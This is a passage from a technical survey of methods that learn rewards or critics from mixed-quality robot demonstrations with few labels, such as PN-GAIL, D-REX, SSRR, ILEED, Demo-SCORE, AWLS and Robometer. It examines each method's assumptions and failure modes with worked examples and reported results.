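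The second fault is that 2IWIL can give a common poor action more total influence than a rarer good one, even though it multiplies each step's influence by its confidence. Suppose that in the same state, a poor action with confidence 0.2 appears five times as often as a good action with confidence 0.8. The poor action's relative influence is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the good action's is 0.8.

PN-GAIL also uses the probability that a step is *not* optimal. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a step comes from the policy, PN-GAIL trains the discriminator to maximise

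average over the policy's steps of ln D + average over recorded steps of [r ln(1 − D) + (1 − r) ln D].

A recorded step with low confidence now counts mostly as an example of what to avoid. With an ideal discriminator, the policy's reward for a recorded step can't exceed −ln(1 − r), however common the step is. That limit is 0.22 for the poor action and 1.61 for the good one. The reward has no such limit under 2IWIL.

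Liu and colleagues tested this on Pendulum, where the policy has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Four fifths of the demonstrations came from a mediocre policy, and 200 of 1,000 recorded steps had confidence labels. An optimal policy scores −117 and a random one −1,201. PN-GAIL's average return was −466, compared with −698 for CAIL and −1,074 for T-REX. Liu and colleagues built the rankings for CAIL and T-REX from the confidence labels, so the three methods had related but not identical information.

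People may not be able to supply such labels. In these experiments the confidences came from the true reward or from existing data, and few people could say whether one movement of a robot arm has a 60% or an 80% chance of being optimal. PN-GAIL still performed well on Pendulum with random noise in the labels, but that noise was independent from step to step, whereas a person may misjudge a whole kind of movement. Rankings are easier to obtain but don't convert well into confidences. When Zhang and colleagues spaced confidences evenly along a ranking of the Reacher recordings, 2IWIL scored between −23 and −34, roughly the same as plain AIRL.

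### Treating unlabelled frames as failures

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, spread a simpler judgement, whether a camera image shows the task already solved. Their simulated robot arm has to put an object in a box, insert one, slide one or stack a toy banana. In one version of the method, an annotator marks every frame in a few successful episodes as solved (r = 1) or not (r = 0). All frames from unlabelled episodes count as 0. A network R then minimises

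average over annotated frames of [−r ln R − (1 − r) ln(1 − R)] + average over unlabelled frames of [−ln(1 − R)].

Many of the zeros are wrong because the researchers annotated each successful episode with a probability of 1 in 128. More than 99% of the successes therefore went into the unlabelled set as apparent failures.

The method can still work because wrong 0 labels lower the scores of successful frames without necessarily changing their order. Suppose half of the unlabelled episodes succeed, and their final frames look just like the annotated ones. Such frames are twice as common in the annotated set as in the unlabelled set, so the loss is lowest when they score 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, instead of 1. Frames that never show success still score near 0. The main risk is a success that looks unlike any annotated one, such as one with the banana at an unusual angle. Those frames appear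 only with the label 0, so the network learns to treat them as failures.

In the other version, the annotator picks out successful episodes but doesn't mark frames. The method then assumes that the task is unsolved until the same time t₀ in all of these episodes and solved afterwards. This assumption is crude, but Konyushkova and colleagues refine the labels in later rounds.

Both versions use the learned reward for offline reinforcement learning on about 8,000 episodes per task. With 181 to 371 successful episodes and no frame labels, the refined method came close to the results with the true reward in several cases. Plain cloning reached one to two thirds of those results. Marking the frames of 16 to 47 episodes gave policies of similar quality, so labelling the frames of a few episodes could replace labelling several times as many whole episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that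 imperfect reward models often produced useful policies.

### How self-training can reinforce an error

The refinement is a form of self-training, in which a model's predictions for unlabelled data become labels for the next round of training. This can spread the information in a few labels across many demonstrations, along with any mistakes in the model's predictions.

Suppose a critic gives an unlabelled Square recording a 60% chance of being good. If the next round uses 0.6 as the target, the critic learns nothing from its own prediction, because the cross-entropy loss is already lowest at 0.6. Many self-training methods instead round the prediction, so the recording counts as good and training pushes its score towards 100%. Scores of similar recordings rise too, because the same network produces them, and one that was at 45% may pass 50% and count as good in the following round. This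 spreads the label correctly if the first prediction was right, but if the recording was poor, it turns a slight error into a confident one and distorts the scores of similar recordings.

The early rounds matter most because they rely on the fewest real labels. If the only labelled good operator works quickly, a critic may at first give a slow, careful operator a slightly low score. After several rounds, it may rate every slow recording as bad. Adding more unlabelled recordings of slow operators wouldn't correct this, because the critic would mislabel those too and then learn from them.

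Konyushkova and colleagues reduce the risk by splitting the episodes into two halves and training a separate network on each. Each network labels the other half, so neither trains on its own labels. They also keep the predictions as numbers between 0 and 1 instead of rounding them. Splitting helps against errors that one network memorised from its own half, but it can't remove errors that both networks share. Both start from the same t₀ and the same false zeros.

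CAIL also has a feedback loop, because its reward and confidences affect each other. But every update to the confidences uses the original ranking, which the method never changes. PN-GAIL's classifier makes its predictions once, before imitation begins, so its errors don't grow during imitation, but nothing corrects them either.

### Similarity as an explicit penalty

MESSI, which Audiffren, Valko and others presented in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), writes the similarity assumption into the loss. It starts from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of trajectories of unknown quality. Maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward to the expert demonstrations. The other trajectories add a penalty proportional to

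Σ s(τ, τ′) (w·Φ(τ) − w·Φ(τ′))², summed over pairs of trajectories,

where w·Φ(τ) is the return, as in the section on rankings, and s(τ, τ′) is large for similar trajectories and close to zero for dissimilar ones. The penalty discourages rewards that give similar trajectories very different returns. It doesn't assign a quality label to any trajectory, so there are no predicted labels to feed back into the training. In tests on simulated highway driving and a grid world, the unlabelled trajectories improved on maximum-entropy IRL alone.

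Suppose two recordings differ by 100 time steps and have a similarity of 0.9, while two others differ by two knocks against the peg and have a similarity of 0.1. If time is measured in hundreds of steps, the first pair adds 0.9 w_time² to the penalty and the second adds 0.1 × (2w_knock)², or 0.4 w_knock². The penalty therefore restrains the weight on time more than the weight on knocks, which helps if the user cares about gentle handling but does harm if the user cares about speed. The designer can't tell from the unlabelled recordings whether the penalty helps, because that depends on the similarity function they chose.

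The other methods make the same kind of choice less visibly, through the design of a network and its inputs. The assumption that similar demonstrations have similar quality is weakest where a tiny difference decides the outcome. Two attempts to place a glass on a shelf can be almost identical until one stops a centimetre short of the edge. A method that spreads labels by overall resemblance will tend to assign both the same quality.

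### How few labels have researchers tested?

The smallest labelled sets in these experiments range from two recordings to a hundred ratings:

| Method | Labels | How they spread | Output | Smallest labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROFI | Ranking of some recordings | A reward network scores every state | Reward, policy | 5% of recordings (ten for Hopper) |
| R4 | Rating classes | Through the reward network | Reward, policy | 100 ratings per person and task |
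| CAIL | Ranking of some recordings | Step weights adjust to fit the ranking | Weights, reward, policy | 2 of 200 recordings |
| PN-GAIL | Confidence in some steps | A classifier predicts the rest | Confidences, policy | 1% of steps for Ant, 3% for Hopper |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | Successful episodes or solved frames | A classifier scores every frame | Reward, policy | 16 episodes with marked frames |

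The evidence for working with very few labels is strongest for CAIL and PN-GAIL. PN-GAIL's datasets are small, with 600 recorded steps for Ant and 100 for Hopper, so the lowest shares in the table correspond to about six and three labelled steps. Its performance was only slightly worse with so few labels. Konyushkova and colleagues used a few dozen annotated episodes and thousands of unannotated ones, which is closest to the situation where a critic is most valuable.

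However, only R4's experiments used labels from people. In the other tests with few labels, these came from a known reward or from demonstrations of known quality. Accuracy matters most when there are very few labels. In one TROFI test, the researchers moved 20% of the ranked recordings to wrong positions, and the score on one dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. There, many correct comparisons could outweigh the wrong ones. With two ranked recordings, a single mistake reverses the only comparison. A CAIL user who misjudged pairs as often as the crowd workers in the T-REX experiments would run a considerable risk of teaching the system the opposite of what they intended. Choosing two recordings of obviously different quality would reduce that risk, but such a pair provides little information about the finer differences between good and adequate attempts.

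## Can demonstrations be ranked without human labels?

Several methods avoid the risk of wrong labels by not using a ranker. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too, so each method needs an assumption in place of the labels. Depending on the method, the assumption is that random noise makes behaviour worse, that skilled people act alike, that good demonstrations are the ones a robot can imitate successfully, or that quality in one task resembles quality in others.

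### Ranking by noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) creates its own ranked set by spoiling copies of the demonstrator to different degrees. Brown, Goo and Niekum describe four steps:

1. Clone a policy from the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and is otherwise the clone's own choice.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with less noise counting as better.
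4. Train T-REX on this ranking, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under the learned reward.

In the simulated robot tasks, the clone was trained on a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. Five runs at each of 20 noise levels gave 100 ranked runs. The Atari experiments used ten demonstrations per game and 20 runs at each of five noise levels.

The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random play and that the clone gets steadily worse as noise increases. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β without noise, and noise replaces its choice with a random action with probability ε. If there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best, the probability of a suboptimal action is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.6, this rises from 0.4 without noise to 0.7 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 1. More suboptimal actions don't always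 lower the return, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. But Brown, Goo and Niekum found that the clones' average returns in nine tasks fell almost steadily to the level of random play as noise increased.

The table shows the returns of the resulting policies, taking the best of three training runs for each task:

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
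| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It also outscored agents trained on a constant reward of +1 per step in every game except Pong, so survival alone doesn't explain its results. But in Hopper, GAIL, an imitation method, scored 2,700 without any ranking.

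The Pong demonstrations won by 3.7 points on average, while the D-REX policy lost by 9.5. Game length may be the reason, as it probably was for T-REX, because a clone that acts mostly at random loses quickly.

The Atari rankings were partly manual. The learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and some agents then remained at the start screen instead of playing. For each game, the researchers therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the task into the reward.

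All the demonstrators in these experiments were partly trained programs, so the results don't show how well D-REX handles human habits. If an operator always hovers above the peg, for example, the clone hovers too. Random actions interrupt the hovering, so hovering is most common in the runs that D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward would probably favour it.

### How much does the noise hurt?

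Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticize D-REX for using the order of the noise levels but ignoring their size. They prove that for three runs with increasing noise, D-REX's loss puts the return of the middle run halfway between the other two. With noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, the 1% run gets the same return as it would with 50% noise.

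The theorem assumes that training can set the three returns freely. In practice, one network scores all the states, and a run with 1% noise contains nearly the same states as a run with none, so it would be hard to train the network to give the noisy run half the return of the noise-free one. D-REX also spaces its noise levels fairly evenly. More seriously, equal increases in noise don't reduce performance equally.

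To measure the damage, the researchers added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four numbers depend on the task and the policy. On such a curve, a policy might keep 98% of its return at 10% noise, 50% at 30% noise and only 2% at 50% noise, after which more noise hardly matters. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption. If the scores only serve to filter recordings, the objection matters little, because D-REX still gets the order right. It matters more for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the rewards affect which behaviour is best.

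Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with a numerical target. It first uses AIRL, the imitation method underlying CAIL, to obtain a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to that policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores, which smooths out errors in individual runs. It then trains a new reward R to match the curve by minimising

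average of (Σ R(s, a) − σ(η))² over the noisy runs,

where the sum covers all the steps in a run. AIRL's reward is most reliable for behaviour like that of its current policy, so the researchers also add noise during AIRL training. This makes the rough reward a better judge of noisy runs.

The correlation between SSRR's learned rewards and the true rewards was 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant. D-REX's correlation was about 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant. For D-REX on Hopper, the paper gives both 0.80 and −0.02, perhaps from different versions of the generated data. SSRR's policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, and D-REX's by 39% to 89%. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay also used a person's demonstrations to teach a real robot a topspin stroke in table tennis. The robot's shots were 32% faster than the person's and had 40% more topspin.

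SSRR still depends on the rough reward, which AIRL learns by treating flawed demonstrations as behaviour to imitate. If AIRL's reward favours hovering, SSRR's probably will too. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) add two criticisms of noise that apply to their own earlier method as well as to D-REX: the damage depends on whether the noise hits a critical moment, and random noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They report that degrading the behaviour systematically instead gave rewards that were at least as accurate.

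### Ranking copies is not ranking people

D-REX and SSRR both rank runs that they generate. They set the noise level of each run, so they can order the runs without human labels. The 300 Square recordings have no such noise level, because the worse operators are not the better operators with noise added. D-REX doesn't rank the original demonstrations. It trains one clone on all of them, which blends good and bad operators, and then adds noise to make the clone worse.

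The learned reward could still score people's recordings, as any T-REX network can. But it would have learned to distinguish a competent clone from one that moves at random half the time, while the six operators probably differ in their pauses, detours and grips. It may therefore give all six high scores.

Brown, Goo and Niekum compared predicted returns with true returns, on both the original demonstrations and better runs, and found fairly strong agreement in most tasks. However, those runs came from different stages of a program's training. A more direct test would be to score the Square recordings with a D-REX reward and compare the scores with the operators' tiers.

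D-REX also has to run its noisy clones, whereas L2D needs only the recorded demonstrations. Running the clones is harmless in a video game, but a real robot arm that moves at random can damage itself or its surroundings.

### Ranking by agreement

If several people demonstrate the same task, a program can look for the behaviour they have in common and treat departures from it as errors. ILEED, described in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), does this and also uses who made each recording. The paper's example is a large collection of chess games in which the players' names are known but their strengths are not.

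ILEED assumes that everyone is a noisy version of the same expert. If person i has expertise ρ in state s, between 0 and 1, the probability that they take action a is

πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|,

where π* is the expert's policy and |A| is the number of possible actions. A person with ρ = 1 acts like the expert, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. For continuous actions such as arm movements, lower expertise widens the spread around the expert's actions instead. ILEED learns π* and everyone's expertise together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. Expertise can vary between states, so one person can be good at grasping the nut and poor at placing it.

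ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included grid worlds, chess endgames and human recordings of robot tasks. However, it did worse than L2D in Kuhar and colleagues' test with familiar operators.

The model confuses skill with consistency, however. Suppose that when the nut is above the peg, an operator can either hover or lower it. Operator A always hovers. Operators B and C lower the nut 80% of the time and hover otherwise. If each contributes the same number of actions, ILEED's average loss per action is as follows:

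| Operator | Hovers | Loss if the expert always hovers | Loss if the expert always lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Average | 47% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Hovering has the lower loss, so ILEED would choose it as the expert's behaviour. It would rate A as an expert and B and C as no better than random, even though two of the three operators usually lower the nut and lowering is the more common action overall. A's perfect consistency outweighs the agreement between B and C, who would have to lower the nut about 89% of the time for lowering to have the lower loss.

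The example breaks ILEED's assumption, because A is not a noisy version of someone who lowers the nut. But the answer can be ambiguous even if the assumption holds. An expert who sensibly waits 20% of the time looks exactly like a less skilled version of an expert who never waits. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the true policy minimises their loss, but other policies may minimise it too. They can rule these out only under further conditions, including that the program already has the correct description of which skills each state requires.

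### Separating bias from noise

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address part of this problem with IRLEED, which gives each person two kinds of error. Person i acts on a biased reward r + εᵢ instead of the true reward r, and chooses actions with a precision βᵢ:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the future return that person i expects from action a under the biased reward. IRLEED can now describe operator A as very precise but biased towards hovering. If every bias is zero and the program ignores how actions affect later states, IRLEED reduces to ILEED.

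The extra flexibility makes it harder to tell what people have in common. IRLEED could fit all the demonstrations by setting the shared reward to zero and putting each person's preferences into their bias. The practical version therefore penalises large biases, which pushes whatever people share into the shared reward. If six operators all hover because of the same awkward phone, hovering would still look desirable. Precise people also have more influence on the shared reward, since each person's contribution to its updates is proportional to βᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

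The IRLEED experiments show that modelling bias helps when demonstrators' biases differ. In a simulated lunar landing task with three precise but biased demonstrators, the ILEED policy achieved 85% of the best demonstrator's return, and the IRLEED policy achieved 114%. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, both reached 105%. The researchers generated each demonstrator's bias at random, so the biases had no common direction. A bias shared by all the demonstrators would be a much harder test.

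### Letting the robot's results decide

Demo-SCORE judges demonstrations by what happens when a robot imitates them. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start from successful demonstrations that use different strategies. One person might succeed in picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon easily slips out of the robot's gripper when held that way. The researchers argue that even human experts struggle to spot such weaknesses, and that people's idea of quality doesn't always match what a robot can do.

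Demo-SCORE first trains a policy on all the demonstrations. It runs the policy at several stages of training and records which runs succeed. A small classifier q then learns to predict from a single state s whether the run it came from succeeded. For a run of T steps, the loss is the average over its states of

−y ln q(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − q(s)),

where y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Every state gets the label of its whole run, much as L2D gives every segment the tier of its recording.

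The classifier then scores the original demonstrations, and Demo-SCORE keeps those whose average predicted chance of success is higher than the average over the runs used for training. To avoid using a classifier that has memorised one batch of runs, Demo-SCORE trains a separate classifier for each earlier stage and keeps the one that best predicts the outcomes at the last stage. Without this check, the average success rate in the Square task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

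On the Square task, training on all the demonstrations gave a success rate of 79.9%. Adding the policy's own successful runs raised it to 88.2%, while Demo-SCORE reached 94.4%. With fewer than 100 trial runs in total, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%. On four real-robot tasks, it raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points.

The Square demonstrations came from one skilled person and two scripted programs that grip the nut in different places. The classifier mainly had to tell a few distinct strategies apart, so the result provides little evidence about differences in human skill. A harder real-robot task, filling a cup with jellybeans, included 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 by experts, and the rate of complete success rose from 0% to 20%.

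Demo-SCORE can also discard a good strategy because it is rare. If only five of 200 people approach a strawberry from the side, the policy may imitate that approach badly and fail, although it might have succeeded with more examples. And if the first policy never succeeds, the classifier has nothing to learn from. In the jellybean task, the researchers avoided this problem by giving credit for each completed part.

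### What a success signal misses

AWLS also learns from success, but it needs no trial runs. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, train a critic in the reinforcement learning sense, using a discounted reward for success, so earlier successes count for more. The critic gives each recorded action an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected return after action a in state s, and V is a somewhat optimistic baseline for the recorded actions in that state. AWLS rescales the advantages to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each action a weight of exp(3A), which ranges from 1 to about 20. It then adjusts a cloned policy to follow the high-weight actions more closely.

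Tang and colleagues tested the critic on four simulated tasks for a robot hand. Half of the demonstrations came from expert programs, and half from the same programs with noise added. In 85% to 92% of random pairs, depending on the task, the clean action had a higher advantage than the noisy one. They stress that the critic never received the labels "clean" and "noisy", but it did receive something close to them. The expert programs nearly always succeeded without the noise and succeeded less than 20% of the time with it, so success alone almost separates the two groups.

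A test on human recordings is more informative. The researchers reviewed every step of 70 demonstrations in which a person steered a real robot arm to insert a tube, and marked three kinds of flaw. They then counted how many of the marked steps had an advantage below the median for their recording. If the critic's advantages were unrelated to a flaw, about 50% of the steps marked with it would fall below the median.

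| Flaw | Marked steps | Share in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 978 | 64.0% |
| Hesitation | 484 | 71.3% |
| Jerky movement | 294 | 50.7% |

The critic detected detours and hesitation to some extent but did not detect jerky movement at all. The reward explains this difference, since detours and hesitation delay success, while a jerk may not. Yet Bassi found that jerk is a good indicator of skill among Square recordings of similar length, so the critic misses something that a human ranker might care about.

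The advantages are still useful for training. On the simulated hand tasks, shuffling them among the actions lowered the policy's success rate by 6.9 percentage points, to about the level of plain cloning. On five real-robot tasks, AWLS succeeded in 65 of 100 trials, compared with 45 for the cloned policy it started from.

### Learning quality from other tasks

A critic could also learn what good behaviour looks like from other tasks and apply it to a new one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer builds on a model that already handles images and text, and takes as input an instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and one or two videos.

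Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The progress loss teaches the model to estimate how far the task has advanced in each frame. In an expert video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- The preference loss is the cross-entropy for predicting which of two videos follows the instruction better.
- The success loss teaches the model to recognise frames in which the task is complete.

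The progress targets assume that an expert advances at a steady pace, so they rise even while the expert hovers. They are also hard to define for failed attempts, where the robot may get close and then drop the object. Comparisons avoid this problem because a failed attempt only has to rank below a successful one.

Liang and colleagues build the comparisons without new human judgements. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores. Others pair videos of different tasks, and the video that matches the instruction ranks higher. The rest each use a single expert video, pairing a stretch played forwards with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards. The labels still come partly from people, who had to decide which attempts in the original datasets were expert demonstrations and which were failures.

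The preference loss resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but the model takes both videos as input together instead of scoring each one separately and subtracting the scores. Its preferences therefore don't have to fit a single scale, and could in principle put A above B, B above C and C above A. The progress estimates do give each video its own score.

Every clip has eight frames, spread evenly over the chosen stretch of video. The researchers fixed this number so that the model could not use a clip's length to judge its quality, a shortcut that L2D's time stamps allow. Fixing the number also removes most information about speed. If one operator makes the same movements as another at half the pace, their eight frames look the same.

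The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories recorded at three institutions, some with robots absent from the training data. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's running text), and the best competing model scored 0.50. Without ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82% of the pairs were in the right order.

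Most of this ability came from the comparisons. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31, although its estimates rose almost perfectly with time in successful videos. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including them raised it to 0.64. A critic can evidently track progress through a good attempt and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

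Liang and colleagues used Robometer to filter unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing many different things. For each instruction, Robometer picked the 100 most suitable stretches, and the researchers trained a policy on them. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, the policy's success rate averaged 4.5 times that of the best alternative. The alternatives also found many relevant stretches, but more of these showed failed or clumsy attempts. The result reflects both finding the right task and finding good attempts at it. It doesn't show that Robometer could distinguish the better from the okay operators in the Square data, where every attempt succeeds.

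Robometer also relies only on video. Liang and colleagues note that it has no direct information about contact forces or how firmly the robot holds an object. It could therefore give the highest score to a demonstration in which the operator forces the nut down.

### When does a small ranked set still add information?

A ranking adds most when the user has to trade one goal against another, as in the earlier choice between a fast recording with three knocks against the peg and a slower one with a single knock. Adding noise can't show which is better, because noise tends to make an attempt both slower and clumsier. D-REX would learn that slow, clumsy attempts are bad, but not how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a knock. AWLS's critic would score the faster recording higher, since both succeed. The user could show which is better with a single comparison.

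Rankings also help when operators have a consistent habit. If a ranker who doesn't share the habit prefers immediate lowering, that one comparison would contradict ILEED's estimate for the three operators.

A few labels may be more useful for correcting an existing critic than for training one from scratch. AWLS's advantages capture detours and hesitation, and a simple measurement captures jerk. A dozen ranked recordings might be enough to decide how to weight these two signals, though they are far too few to train a network to recognise detours.

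Robometer's results offer some support for combining general and specific training. On a separate dataset of robot failures, its Kendall's τ was 0.44 without further training and about 0.8 after training on that dataset. The underlying image-and-text model, trained on the same dataset but without Robometer's general training, reached at most 0.10. But the dataset has 11,000 trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on a few dozen would help.

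A ranked set adds much less if the user only wants the task done and the robot can practise safely. Trial runs then measure what the user cares about and can reveal weaknesses that a ranker could miss. But they don't necessarily take less work than ranking. For the spoon task, Chen, Lessing and colleagues used 125 trial runs, each marked as a success or a failure, to filter 40 demonstrations.

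## When can the critic's ranking of new demonstrations be trusted?

A ranked set is worth collecting only if the critic's judgements also hold for recordings that the ranker never sees. This requires five specific assumptions, in addition to the general premise that similar behaviour has similar quality. Most of the five can fail without lowering the critic's accuracy on recordings like those in the ranked set, so high accuracy on such recordings is not enough reason to trust the critic on others.

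### The labels follow one standard

A critic gives each recording a single score, so it can learn only one way of weighing speed, care and everything else. The rankings may mix more than one, either because two rankers have different priorities or because one ranker switches between standards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, distinguish judging a decision from judging its outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question influences which they choose. In the Square task, an operator might swing the nut at the peg and happen to hit it. A ranker who judges the outcome will put that attempt above a slower, more careful one, while a ranker who judges the operator's decisions will put it below.

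Conflicting standards are easy to miss if each ranker labels different recordings. Suppose one ranker judges outcomes and labels the fast operators, while another judges decisions and labels the slow ones. The critic may learn that recklessness is acceptable at high speed and bad at low speed. No recording has two labels, so the conflict doesn't show in the data. Having both rankers label the same 20 recordings would expose it.

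### Each segment deserves the label of its recording

L2D and T-REX compare short segments, but the ranker judged whole recordings. How much this matters depends on how often poor segments occur. Suppose 30% of the segments in a bad recording are poor, and 5% of those in a good one. If training draws one segment at random from each recording, there are four possibilities:

| Segment from the bad recording | Segment from the good recording | Share of pairs | Effect of the label |
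|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | 66.5% | No difference in quality to learn from |
| Poor | Poor | 1.5% | No difference in quality to learn from |
| Poor | Fine | 28.5% | Correct order |
| Fine | Poor | 3.5% | Wrong order |

So 68% of the pairs show no difference, and the labels order about 89% of the others correctly. The wrong labels do little harm. A critic that could only tell fine segments from poor ones would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring fine segments 2.1 higher, because that gap corresponds to an 89% probability that the fine segment is ranked above the poor one.

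The uninformative pairs are more dangerous, because each still has a label that puts one segment above the other. A critic that measures only quality would order about half of them correctly by chance, so it can't order more than 62.5% of all pairs correctly (28.5% plus half of 68%). It can beat that figure only by using some other difference between the recordings, such as the way one operator holds the gripper. In this example, a training accuracy of 90% would therefore suggest that the critic had learned something other than quality.

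Combining segments makes up for much of the noise. For a good and a bad recording with five segments each, counting the poor segments ranks the two correctly 74% of the time, incorrectly 5% of the time, and as tied 21% of the time. This assumes that poor segments occur independently and that the critic detects all of them. Longer recordings would produce fewer ties.

The assumption fails when the quality of a segment depends on what happens outside it. Suppose some operators notice a bad grip on the nut and regrip it, while others carry on and drop it. The ranker prefers the recordings without a drop, so segments with a regrip appear mainly in higher-ranked recordings. The critic may then give a high score to an operator who keeps regripping the nut for no reason.

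### Quality adds up over time

Most reward models assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. L2D makes a related assumption, since Kuhar and colleagues describe a recording's quality as a majority vote of its parts.

Knox and colleagues argue that partial return is a poor description of how people judge segments. In their example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a similar danger but scrapes the wall. The first segment has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, though most people would presumably prefer the escape.

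Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events,

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [partial return of σ + V*(last state)],

where V* is the best return still available from a state. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and two steps away from it have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both cases. When chance plays a role, the full definition adds up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q* is the expected return after taking action a and then acting optimally. Good or bad luck then has no effect on regret, so the model describes someone who judges decisions.

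To find out which model fits people better, the researchers taught hired online workers a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The final data contain 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57% and 54% for a typical choice. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

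The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With sets of 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the partial return model. With 181 or more, the rewards from both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to improve the results for partial return, so the comparison doesn't favour regret. But the workers knew the dollar value of every event, and someone judging robot recordings has no such values to go by.

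The partial return and regret models agree on whole recordings if the environment is deterministic and every attempt starts in the same state and runs to the end. They differ on segments that begin or end in different situations, such as those L2D and T-REX train on. However, regret is harder to use because it depends on V*, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that partial return remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler.

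*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learned function then resembles the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. This mistake may be useful for filtering, because the critic would score how well an operator handled each situation instead of how favourable the situation was.

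Some standards don't fit either model. For example, checking the grip once is sensible, but checking it five times is fussy. A critic that scores each segment separately will score the fifth check about as highly as the first, unless its input includes a record of the earlier checks.

### The ranked set covers the ways of doing well and badly

Bayesian REX, the version of T-REX that draws many reward functions, shows what happens when behaviour falls outside the ranked set. Each sampled function fits the ranking, so their disagreement about a new run indicates how much the ranking leaves open. In the game Breakout, Brown and colleagues used 12 ranked runs, the best of which scored 32. They then evaluated several policies that were not in the ranked set:

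| Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four partly trained policies | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Policy trained on a learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

The policy that never releases the ball can't score, but the critic's mean prediction for it is higher than for any of the four partly trained policies. None of the ranked runs had failed in that way. The excellent policy has the highest mean but also by far the lowest 5th percentile. Brown and colleagues think its 5th percentile is so low because the ranked runs never reached the top rows of bricks, and so could not rule out that only the lower rows should be hit.

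The same can happen with the Square recordings. If all the good operators in the ranked set grip the nut from the left, the labels do not determine the score of a skilled operator who grips it from the right. Labelling another 50 recordings by the same people would not change this.

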